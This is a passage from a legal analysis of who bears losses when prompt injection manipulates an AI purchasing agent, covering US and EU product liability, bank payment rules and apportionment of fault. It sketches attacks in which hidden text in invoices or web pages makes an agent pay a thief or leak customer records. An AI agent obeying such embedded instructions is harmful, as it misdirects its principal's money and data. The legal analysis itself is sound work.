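The products Restatement requires a maker to design out a risk when it can reasonably do so, instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk in place. It rejects the view in a comment to section 402A, which suggested that a good warning could replace a safer design because a seller may assume that people read and follow warnings. The Restatement's rule is better for agents because the builder writes the payment software once, while 500 distributors would each have to read the warning, understand it and keep following it as their staff changed.

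A warning is more useful for risks that remain after sensible design or appear later. Section 10 of the products Restatement recognises a duty to warn after sale if the risk is serious and the seller can identify and reach the people affected. A builder that runs its agent online has its customers' email addresses, so it would have little excuse for not warning them about a working attack.

### Whether an AI agent counts as a product

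The products Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible personal property, but lets courts include other things that companies distribute in a similar way. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot app heavily, killed himself. The company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

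In May 2025, a federal trial court in Florida let the plaintiff's claim proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), the court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas its characters expressed.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes it as confirming that courts look at what software does, an approach they had already taken to social media platforms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the product question is still open and notes that the case settled before the court reached the merits. The ruling is one trial court's decision on a motion to dismiss, and there appears to be no appellate decision on AI agents.

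In a group of California lawsuits over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product. Its filings call ChatGPT a "software based service", and the National Law Review observes that this description would be decisive if the court accepted it, because product liability does not apply to services.

A purchasing agent fits the *Garcia* distinction better than a chatbot does, because a $40,000 bank transfer is not an idea or an expression. The builder would have a stronger argument that it provides a service, especially if it runs the agent on its own servers and adapts it to each buyer. If courts accept that argument, a builder could avoid strict liability by hosting the same code it could have sold for installation. That result would be strange, because hosting gives the builder more control over safety.

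*Garcia* also bears on the model developer's liability. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the court kept Google in the case because Google had allegedly "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. Google denied creating, designing or managing any part of the app. Under section 5 of the products Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A developer that only sells access to a general model would not meet the second condition, but one whose engineers helped the builder connect the model to a payment system might.

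### Criminal misuse and changes by the deployer

Manufacturers must allow for foreseeable misuse, but courts differ on whether that includes crime. The cases on fertiliser bombs and cockpit doors were partly claims about defective design, and the distinction between them also applies to AI agents. Software that decides whom to pay is more like the cockpit door than the fertiliser.

OpenAI is defending a case in Florida that alleges ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at a university in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Even a ruling for OpenAI would help only a little in defending a builder whose agent was manipulated by an outsider, because the alleged criminal in this case was the product's own user.

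Builders can also blame changes the deployer made. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker's hand went through it. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a substantial change that made a safe machine dangerous. A distributor that wrote its own code to bypass the supplier register would be in the employer's position.

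The analysis changes if the builder supplied the dangerous option. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), a forklift's maker had designed the overhead guard to be removable, and the same court let the design claim go forward. If the distributor opened its customer records to the agent by ticking a box in the builder's settings, the builder can hardly call that an alteration. Even after a real alteration, the maker may have had a duty to warn against it, as the New York court held in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its guard.

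### Financial loss and the AI LEAD Act

Strict product liability in the United States generally covers financial loss only if it results from injury or from damage to other property. The distributor would therefore have to sue under its contract, and the customers would have to sue for negligence.

A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would change this. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. As introduced, it would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the customers' $1,000,000 loss would qualify. The bill would also hold deployers liable as developers if they substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

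Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027. If it lapses, supporters would have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is leaving the Senate.

### The European directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) settles most of the questions that American courts have left open. Article 4 defines products to include software. Under the preamble, this covers both installed software and online services, so OpenAI's argument in California would fail. A company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

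A product is defective under Article 7 if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its foreseeable uses and any safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to the preamble, a security vulnerability can make a product defective, and a maker whose product can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe.

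The claimant doesn't have to prove that a safer design was available. A product also isn't defective merely because someone sells a better one, so a rival's supplier register would be only one piece of evidence about what the public can expect.

Articles 4 and 8 decide who is liable. In the invented case they would apply as follows, if the harm were of a kind that the directive covers:

- The builder is liable as the manufacturer, and so is any company that puts its own brand on the agent. The builder also answers for a defective model that it chose to integrate.
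- The model developer is liable if its model was defective and made the agent defective. Under Article 11 it escapes if it proves that the real fault lay in the builder's design.
- The distributor is not liable simply for using the agent. It would count as a manufacturer if it had developed the agent for its own use, or had substantially modified one that it bought. Using a setting that the builder provided would probably not be enough, because the builder should already have assessed that risk.
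- If the builder or the model developer is outside the EU, its importer or its authorised representative in the EU is liable too.

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody developed or supplied it commercially. If a builder adds an exempt model to a commercial agent, the builder alone is liable for the model's defects.

### Evidence, updates and the state of the art

Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes each easier to prove. Once a claimant has shown a plausible case, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. American litigants already have broad disclosure rights, but such rights are new in much of Europe. They could give a claimant access to the agent's logs and the builder's own attack tests.

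Under Article 10 a court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as required;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use; or
- technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and a defect is likely.

The last presumption can also cover causation. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The usefulness of the second presumption depends on the rules it relies on, and *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed a core part of its AI Act.

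A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11 removes that defence if the manufacturer still controls the product and the defect lies in its software, or in the lack of an update needed to keep it safe. Suppose a researcher publishes a new attack in March and the builder leaves its online agent unchanged until a thief copies the attack in June. The builder could not defend itself by arguing that the agent was safe at launch. The directive doesn't require updates, but a builder that omits them bears the risk. The builder is excused if the owner failed to install an update it supplied, but this cannot happen when the builder runs the agent itself.

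Article 11 also contains a state-of-the-art defence, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. It is little help against prompt injection, which is well known even though it has no fix. A builder might use the defence for a trick nobody had described, such as the strangely spaced figures, but a judge could reply that the defect was the unprotected payment, which was easy to discover.

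Under Article 13 of the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also helped to cause the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of someone "exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability of a product". The manufacturer of a defective agent therefore can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker, though it might in an American court. It can ask for a reduction if the injured person was at fault, for example by ignoring an update. Article 15 bars it from using a contract to limit its liability to injured people.

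### What the directive leaves out

Still, the directive would compensate neither claimant in the invented case. It compensates only natural persons, so the distributor cannot claim. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely professional, and the destruction or corruption of private data. The preamble excludes pure financial loss and distinguishes destroyed data from leaked data, so the customers cannot claim for their leaked records or lost money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly concludes that companies selling agents under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money.

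| Loss | US strict product liability | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| The distributor's $40,000 | Generally no; contract applies | No, because the claimant is a company |
| The customers' $1,000,000 | Generally no | No, because it is purely financial |
| A manipulated agent deletes someone's family photos | Disputed, since courts differ on whether data is property | Yes, unless a free backup exists |
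| The same agent deletes a freelancer's client files | Disputed | No, because the data is for professional use |
| A manipulated agent unlocks a door, and an intruder injures someone | Yes, if there is a defect and the crime does not supersede it | Yes, if there is a defect |

The customers would keep their rights under the GDPR, which the directive leaves untouched.

### Which countries have adopted it

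The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a product counts as new if it is substantially modified, even through a software update. A builder that gives an existing agent the power to make payments may therefore bring it under the new law.

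Each member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, and there was no visible progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Germany followed in October with a law that applies from the deadline (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). In Austria, no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules (CMS, *Transposition time updates*, 2026), although the rest of the UK need not.

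A directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. In a country that misses the deadline, a claimant would have to sue under the old national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

The new laws will also differ slightly. Reed Smith reports that Finland will keep denying manufacturers the state-of-the-art defence, and that the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for a claimant to rely on technical complexity.

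### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the European Commission's AI Liability Directive of September 2022, might have helped people who lost only money. It would have covered claims based on fault rather than on a defective product. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. It would not have created a new right to compensation, so the customers would still have needed a national law that covers financial loss.

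The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and formally withdrew it that October. The Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, the MEP responsible for the proposal, told Euronews (2025) that 27 different national systems would now govern AI liability, which would benefit large technology companies.

In October 2026 Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Stanciuc reports that the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. That answer does not address the victims, because a safety rule can require precautions without giving anyone compensation when they fail.

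### Whether the builder becomes an insurer against crime

Critics of strict liability argue that it would turn builders into insurers against theft. A builder can't catch the thieves, and it doesn't know how carefully each distributor manages its suppliers. An insurer can charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them, but a manufacturer mostly charges everyone the same, so careful buyers pay for careless ones. The ruling for the maker of Tylenol also supports this argument.

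The usual argument for holding manufacturers liable is that they can spread losses through their prices, while a single loss may ruin the victim. Justice Roger Traynor made this argument in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about a bottle that exploded in a waitress's hand. By itself, the argument is too broad, because it would justify making an agent's builder pay for every theft, including those no design could prevent.

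The requirement of a defect is a better answer. In states that demand a reasonable alternative design, a builder pays only if a practicable change would have reduced the risk. If the builder already uses a supplier register and a fraudster persuades the accounts staff by telephone to change an account, the builder owes nothing. An insurer would have to pay whether or not a practicable change would have reduced the risk.

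This answer is less secure where claimants needn't show an alternative design. A jury applying the consumer expectations test might decide that nobody expects an agent to pay a thief, in which case every successful attack would prove a defect. The EU directive has a similar gap because it doesn't specify how much risk the public must accept from a technology that nobody can make completely safe. The danger of such broad liability is greatest for model developers, because their models will inevitably fail sometimes. Courts could reduce it by judging the whole agent, including whether its builder had limited what a fooled model could do.

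## Who bears the loss when a manipulated agent sends money

The distributor could also try to recover its $40,000 from the bank that sent it. Payment law has long dealt with thieves who trick one innocent party into moving another's money, and it mostly divides the loss by detailed rules rather than by a general test of who was careless. In the United States, the rules depend on whether the money leaves a business or consumer account.

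### The rules for business accounts

Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers most electronic transfers between businesses. A bank that carries out an unauthorised payment order normally has to refund it. Three sections set out the exceptions and the refund:

- Section 4A-202 gives the bank two ways to hold the customer to an order. It can show that the customer authorised the order or is bound by it under agency law. Or it can show that the two had agreed on a security procedure for checking who sent an order, that the procedure was commercially reasonable, and that the bank followed it in good faith. The order then binds the customer "whether or not authorized", in the words of Minnesota Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*.
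- Section 4A-203 lets the customer escape an unauthorised order that passed the procedure, but only on narrow grounds. Under the Code of Virginia's *Unenforceability of certain verified payment orders*, the customer must prove that two kinds of people did not cause the order, even indirectly: anyone it had entrusted with payments, and anyone who got into its payment systems or obtained security information from a source it controlled. Whether the customer was at fault is irrelevant.
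- Section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the money with interest if neither exception protects it. A customer that carelessly fails to report the problem within a reasonable time, at most 90 days, loses the interest but keeps the refund, under Minnesota Statutes' *Refund of Payment and Duty of Customer to Report* (2024).

A judge decides whether a procedure was commercially reasonable by considering the customer's wishes and usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered, and what similar banks and customers use. If the customer refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to be bound by orders that pass a weaker one, the law treats the weaker one as reasonable. According to the official commentary, banks carry this burden because they choose the procedures and can best judge them, but the law isn't meant to make banks insurers against fraud.

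### Patco and the unread risk scores

Patco, a small building company in Maine, used online banking mainly for weekly payroll payments, the largest of which had been $36,634.74. In May 2009 thieves used an employee's password and answers to security questions to order transfers totalling $588,851.26 over seven days. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, which left Patco with a loss of $345,444.43.

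The bank's software had flagged the thefts as high-risk. It scored every order for risk from 0 to 1,000. Patco's usual scores ran from 10 to 214, and the first theft scored 790. But nobody at the bank monitored the scores or called Patco. A high score only triggered security questions, which the bank had already been asking for every payment above $1 since June 2008, when it lowered the threshold from $100,000. Malware that records keystrokes could therefore capture the answers whenever Patco paid its staff.

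In the First Circuit's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012), Chief Judge Lynch held that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable, given the bank's failures taken together. The bank had raised the risk of fraud, knew that such fraud was increasing, and ignored its own warnings, while other banks with the same software reviewed suspicious payments by hand or added another check.

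Lynch sent the case back without awarding Patco its money, and left open whether a customer has duties of its own when the bank's procedure is inadequate. She also held that Article 4A displaced Patco's negligence claim, though its contract claim might survive. The distributor would therefore gain little from arguing duty and foreseeability against its bank.

### Choice Escrow and the missing second approval

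Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, held buyers' money until property sales closed. Its bank, BancorpSouth, offered "dual control", which required a second employee with a separate password to approve each transfer. Choice declined and signed a waiver. In November 2009, after a warning about online fraud, Choice asked whether the bank could block foreign transfers. The bank said it couldn't and recommended dual control again. Choice declined again, explaining that one person was often alone in the office.

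A virus later gave a thief an employee's password and let the thief imitate that employee's computer. On March 17, 2010, the thief sent $440,000 to Cyprus.

The Eighth Circuit's *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014) left Choice with the whole loss. Judge Wollman found that dual control was reasonable and suited Choice, which had knowingly accepted the risk of not using it. He rejected the argument that a person at the bank must review every payment. The memo line on the stolen transfer read "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that held deposits on houses, but a bank with roughly 400,000 checking customers couldn't be expected to notice. The court also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees.

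Both thieves used valid passwords. Patco's bank had weakened its protection and ignored the warnings it received, while Choice had refused a protection that would probably have stopped the theft. The two rulings are consistent, although *Patco* gives more weight to a bank's failure to review a suspicious payment.

### Whether the agent's payment was authorised

In both cases the thief impersonated the customer. Here the distributor's own agent sends the $40,000 from its usual server with its real credentials, so it correctly passes every identity check. A 2026 IMF note divides a payment into three stages: forming the intention to pay, authorising the payment and settling it. Hidden text corrupts the first stage, while the other two work normally.

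Agency law offers two tests of whether the distributor authorised the payment. An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes its principal, the person it acts for, wants. It has apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act. A court could apply these tests to an AI agent only by analogy, because the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

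*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail. If the agent picks a $95 courier over the post, it probably has authority as long as the price is within the maximum it was given. But an agent's authority also depends on what it was told to do, so being under the $50,000 limit doesn't by itself make the $40,000 payment authorised. The distributor told the agent to pay suppliers, and no reasonable clerk would read that as permission to obey orders hidden in an invoice.

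The comparison with a clerk can also hurt the distributor. A manipulated agent resembles a clerk who is allowed to pay invoices and believes a forged one. That payment is ordinarily authorised, because the employer trusted the clerk to judge invoices and the clerk judged badly. But the agent also resembles a clerk's computer that malware has taken over to pay a thief, and that payment isn't authorised.

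The earlier distinction between attacks on an agent's data and attacks on its task may help here. An invoice with a false account number deceives the agent as it would deceive a clerk. Hidden text that replaces the agent's task is closer to malware, because a stranger is directing the payment tool. On this reasoning, the distributor never gave actual authority for the $40,000 payment. No court appears to have adopted the distinction, and a court might reject it because both kinds of attack work through text the agent was supposed to read.

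Yao also thinks authority should depend on what the user approved. A general request to arrange meetings, as in the Davos sponsorship, should not authorise a five-figure commitment. But a user who knowingly gives an agent blanket authority to pay may share the blame, and the distributor's $50,000 permission is close to that.

The doctrine of apparent authority favours the bank, because the distributor connected the agent to its account and let it send orders to the bank. The thief can't rely on the doctrine, because the thief knew the distributor didn't want to pay.

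Statutes on electronic agents don't settle who bears the loss. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets programs form binding contracts even if no one reviews the contracts. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under these laws, a company can't escape a contract merely because software made it. But they don't address whether an outsider's manipulation breaks the attribution, and the uniform act excludes payment orders under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code.

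Proving what the distributor authorised may be harder than stating the test. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that promotes digital identifiers for companies, argues that existing law can allocate liability but that businesses need practical ways to prove delegated authority. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes two companies' agents that settle a payment using access keys alone. The limits on their authority are recorded on paper and in separate systems that neither agent can read, so there is no clear trail of evidence for a later dispute.

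### Who bears the $40,000

For a business account, the dispute over authority affects the result only when the bank's procedure was inadequate:

| | Bank followed a reasonable procedure in good faith | Bank did not |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor authorised the payment | Distributor bears the loss | Distributor bears the loss |
| Distributor did not authorise it | Distributor bears the loss, unless it can use section 4A-203 | Bank bears the loss |

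Section 4A-203 probably wouldn't relieve the distributor of the loss. The distributor could argue that the attacker only sent an email and never obtained a password or entered the payment system. But the section also covers someone who causes an order indirectly, and a court could easily find that the attacker gained access to the payment system through the agent. That reading is more likely because the section applies regardless of fault.

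The distributor's better argument is that the procedure was unreasonable for a customer whose orders come from an AI agent. In *Patco*, the thieves' unfamiliar computer and internet address helped raise the risk score. A manipulated agent triggers neither warning. The only warning signs left are the payee, the amount and the timing, so a procedure that only confirms the sender's identity gives almost no protection against hidden text.

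That argument depends on what the bank knew and what it offered. A bank would be in a weak position if it knew about the agent and did nothing when its software flagged a first payment to an unfamiliar account. Its position would be strong if it had offered to hold such payments until one of the distributor's employees approved them. Many distributors would refuse that offer because they bought the agent to avoid that work, and they would then be in much the same position as Choice.

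A second approval also has to be independent of the first. Wollman thought dual control was effective partly because two employees were unlikely to fall for the same scam. Two copies of one model could easily both approve the same fraudulent invoice. The second approver should be a person, or software that checks the account against the supplier register.

The distributor might instead pursue the bank that received the money. Under section 4A-207, that bank can generally rely on the account number even if the name on the order belongs to somebody else, unless it knows the name and number don't match. But another appeals court has allowed claims against a receiving bank that knew, or should have known, that the funds came from fraud, though the First Circuit later distinguished that case. An account opened last week that receives $40,000 and is emptied within the hour might support such a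 claim.

If neither bank has to pay, the distributor is left with its claim against the builder. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) records the view that contracts will largely determine how businesses divide such losses. A distributor whose contract disclaims the builder's liability for them may therefore have to bear the loss itself.

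### Consumers and the missing remedy for deception

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and the federal Regulation E protect consumers much better than Article 4A protects businesses. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The consumer then usually bears at most $50 or $500 of the loss, depending on how soon they report it, and the bank bears the rest. The consumer's share can be higher if they ignore a bank statement for more than 60 days.

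This could change the largest claim in the invented case. If the fraudsters used the leaked records to draw $500 from each customer's bank account, the customers' banks would have to refund most of the $1,000,000. Those banks might then sue the distributor or the builder, as the banks did in the Sonic case. If the fraudsters instead called the customers, cited their real orders and persuaded each to send $500, the transfers would be authorised and the customers would ordinarily recover nothing under the Act.

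The main gap in the federal rule is that it generally doesn't protect consumers whom a thief tricks into sending the money themselves. It does protect those tricked into revealing a password, because the thief then initiates the transfer.

Suppose a consumer has an agent that pays household bills, and hidden text in a bill makes it send $500 to a thief. The bank could argue that the consumer gave the agent access to the account. A consumer who gives a card or password to another person generally bears the loss from any payments that person makes with it, even beyond their instructions, until the consumer tells the bank to stop allowing them. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) applies this rule to AI agents and describes the question of liability between users and their banks as largely settled.

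The law firm's conclusion is convincing when an agent overspends or books a bad flight, but less so when an outsider takes control of the agent. The consumer can argue that the agent is a tool, not a person to whom they gave access, and that the thief used it to initiate the transfer. An official comment to Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the thief obtained the means of access by fraud. The thief here never obtained the password, so the comment doesn't quite fit, but its reasoning supports the consumer. The Consumer Bankers Association also regards the Act's application to agentic payments as uncertain.

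The consumer's case is stronger if the bank supplied the agent. Vissers and Van hamme warn that the danger they showed at bunq is greater when an assistant can operate accounts. If a US bank's own assistant paid a thief because of hidden text in a transfer description, the bank could hardly argue that the customer had handed a password to a third party.

Credit cards follow a different rule. Under Regulation Z, a payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. A cardholder can still dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. In practice the merchant then bears the loss, even if it did nothing wrong.

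### Britain's split between two banks

Since October 2024, the UK has required banks and other payment firms to reimburse victims of "authorised push payment" fraud, in which thieves deceive people into paying them, on the main domestic transfer systems. The sending and receiving firms split the reimbursement equally, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. The scheme covers consumers, small charities, and businesses that have fewer than ten employees and a small turnover or balance sheet. A firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a victim who was grossly negligent, unless that person was vulnerable.

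The equal split makes the receiving bank pay for letting a thief use one of its accounts. The Payment Systems Regulator reported that firms returned 86 percent of the money lost in covered claims during the first three months. This is good evidence that the scheme compensates victims, but it doesn't show whether the scheme reduces fraud.

Freshfields (2026) raises the scheme as a possible analogy for agents. If the scheme applied to the invoice and the distributor were small enough to qualify, each bank would pay $20,000, before any deduction. A company with 2,000 customers and its own accounts staff may well be too large to qualify.

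The scheme also assumes that a person was deceived about a payment, but the distributor's employee had no belief about the $40,000. A victim in that position might instead argue that the payment was unauthorised. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). Payers usually consent by entering a PIN or using a fingerprint, whether or not an AI system chose the goods. A user who is asleep when the agent pays cannot do either, so the bank would have to rely on the user's earlier consent to a series of payments and argue that this one belonged to the series.

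A British consumer could therefore have two routes to a refund, although the bank might argue that neither fits. UK and EU rules recognise commercial agents who act for a payer but, as Ashurst points out, neither set was written with AI in that role in mind. In July 2026 the UK government consulted on whether its rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agentic payments, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*.

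A drawback of simply extending bank reimbursement to agents is that banks don't control how agents are built. They can delay a first payment to a new account or close a thief's account, but they can't stop a developer from building an agent that follows instructions in an invoice. Participants in the roundtable sponsored by Clifford Chance worried that financial regulators can reach only financial firms, so banks would carry the cost while technology companies stayed outside the rules.

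### Singapore's order of responsibility

In late 2021, hundreds of customers of the Singapore bank OCBC lost millions of dollars to a phishing scam, and the bank volunteered to reimburse them, according to NUS Law's *Liability for Digital Payment Fraud* (2022). Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, grew out of that fraud and replaced voluntary reimbursement with set duties for banks and telecom companies.

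Banks must, among other things, send alerts about outgoing payments, delay risky activity after someone sets up a new digital security token, and give customers a way to freeze their accounts. Telecom companies must filter scam text messages. The loss then falls in a fixed order:

1. The bank pays in full if it failed in one of its duties.
2. If the bank met its duties but the telecom company failed in one, the telecom company pays in full.
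3. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

The customer doesn't have to prove that the company's failure caused the theft, which avoids most of the argument in *Patco*. But if the bank and telecom company both followed the rules, the customer gets nothing, while the British scheme would usually reimburse a similar victim.

The framework covers consumers who enter their details on a fake website or similar platform, which a thief then uses to make a payment. It excludes payments that victims authorise themselves and losses from malware. It would therefore probably not cover a manipulated agent that already holds the credentials, or the distributor. IMDA's working group listed sector-specific liability rules among the ideas worth studying for people with little bargaining power. A rule for agents based on the Singapore model would need to place a duty on the builder, because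 banks and telecom companies don't control what an agent does with an invoice.

### What the card networks have decided

Visa and Mastercard launched programmes for payments by AI agents in 2025, and American Express now has one too. Card networks can change who bears a loss through their own rules, as they did when they introduced chip cards, but they have mostly used these programmes to control who may run an agent and what records it must keep.

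Visa, for example, requires a company that lets users buy through an agent to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Goodwin explains that compliance will probably protect the company from Visa's fines, but won't stop a customer from suing it for breach of contract or for exceeding the authority they gave. Suresh writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that who bears the loss in a dispute remains largely undecided. Suresh runs agentic commerce at Worldpay, a payment company that works with the merchants who could end up paying.

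Suppose hidden text on a web page makes a shopping agent buy $500 of gift cards from an honest shop and send the codes to a thief. The records Visa requires could show that the user had asked only for running shoes. The shop might still lose the $500 if the cardholder disputes the purchase, and would then have to recover it from the company that ran the agent. Goodwin expects large merchants to secure the right to recover such losses by contract, and smaller ones to lack the leverage to do so.

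## Dividing the loss among developer, builder, deployer and user

Companies that lose a negligence case try to pass the loss along, as does the shop that loses the price of the gift cards. Suppose the 2,000 customers prove that the distributor was careless in giving the purchasing agent their records, and that the builder was careless in letting strangers' text control the agent. The court then has to divide the customers' $1,000,000 loss between the two companies and decide what to do about the share of an attacker who will never pay.

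### Joint, several and comparative liability

Under joint and several liability, a claimant can collect the full damages from any party at fault. A party that pays more than its share can demand the excess from the others, a right called contribution. If one party is bankrupt, the others cover its share. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share, so the claimant bears the risk that one of them can't pay.

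Comparative fault determines each party's share of the loss. A jury assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility, and a claimant's own percentage reduces the damages. In an example from the Florida Senate's *Final Bill Analysis*, a claimant who is 5 percent at fault loses 5 percent of the award.

Many states combine these rules. Under the Texas *Civil Practice and Remedies Code*, a defendant normally pays only its own percentage, but one that is more than 50 percent responsible is liable for all the damages. A claimant who is more than 50 percent responsible recovers nothing.

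The customers did nothing careless, so only the other parties' percentages matter to them. The employee who told the agent to process the invoices normally has no separate percentage, because any carelessness by the employee counts as the distributor's. A consumer who used an agent at home would have their own percentage.

In some states, including Indiana, juries must also assign fault to people or companies that nobody has sued. If the customers sued only the distributor and the builder there, and the jury assigned 5 percent of the fault to the model developer, the customers would lose $50,000 of their damages. To recover in full, they would have to sue every company in the chain, including some they would struggle to identify.

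### Whether the attacker gets a share

A defendant can use the same rule to blame the criminal. In 2005 Joseph Pryor robbed and murdered James Santelli in his room at an Indianapolis motel. The owner had hired Pryor about a month earlier without asking about his criminal record, and had given him a master keycard. Pryor quit after two days, but the owner neither took the card back nor deactivated it. In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, the jury set damages at $2,070,000. It assigned 97 percent of the fault to Pryor, 2 percent to the owner and 1 percent to Santelli, which left his estate with $41,400.

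The trial judge thought this split went against the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on the percentages. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that order in 2013 but held that a jury must consider the murderer's fault, because the state's definition of fault includes intentional acts.

A purchasing agent with access to records it doesn't need is a little like that keycard. If a jury assigned 97 percent of the fault for the leak to the attacker and 3 percent to the two companies, each customer who lost $500 would recover $15 from the companies.

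States disagree about whether a careless defendant can reduce its share of the loss by blaming someone who caused the harm intentionally. The Indiana opinion in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013), reprinted in Case Clips, lists Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota as states that, like Indiana, compare careless and intentional conduct. Courts in Kansas, Florida and Tennessee have refused to allow this reduction when the defendant should have guarded against the crime. Florida's fault-sharing statute, as published by the Florida Senate, excludes any action "based upon an intentional tort", and the state's highest court has applied that exclusion to businesses whose carelessness foreseeably led to a crime.

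As a compromise, Section 14 of the Third Restatement's volume on apportionment lets the jury assign the criminal a share, but a party liable for failing to protect the victim from the specific risk of an intentional wrong must pay that share as well as its own. An Indiana appeals court adopted this rule in Santelli's case, as Case Clips (2012) reported, but the state supreme court set that decision aside. It reasoned that the legislature had abolished joint liability in exchange for letting careless claimants recover something. Indiana also gives defendants no right of contribution, so the motel owner could have had to pay Pryor's share without being able to recover it from him.

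The argument for section 14 is that the attacker's share is based on blame, but the victim's loss depends on the missing precaution. The attacker's blame is a poor reason to reduce what the distributor owes for failing to take a precaution against attackers.

The objection to section 14 is that a company with a small share of the fault may have to pay nearly all the damages. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) argue that the Third Restatement's section on carelessness that enables someone else's misconduct looks harmless on its own, but not when read with the rules on scope of liability and apportionment. Their concern applies to the invoice case, where a jury could find the builder only 10 percent responsible and section 14 would make it liable for 80 percent of the damages.

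The model developer might fall outside section 14 even if a jury found it careless. A builder that connects email to payments creates a specific opportunity for theft, so section 14 would cover its failure to guard against thieves. The developer supplied only a general-purpose model and could argue that it had no duty to protect these customers from this kind of theft.

### The $1,000,000 under four rules

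Suppose the jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the attacker, 20 percent to the distributor and 10 percent to the builder. The attacker pays nothing. The amounts the customers can collect are:

| Rule | Most they can collect from the distributor | Most they can collect from the builder | Total recovery | Total if the distributor is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, attacker counted | $200,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
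| Section 14, with several liability otherwise | $900,000 | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Several liability, attacker left out | $666,667 | $333,333 | $1,000,000 | $333,333 |
| Joint and several liability | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

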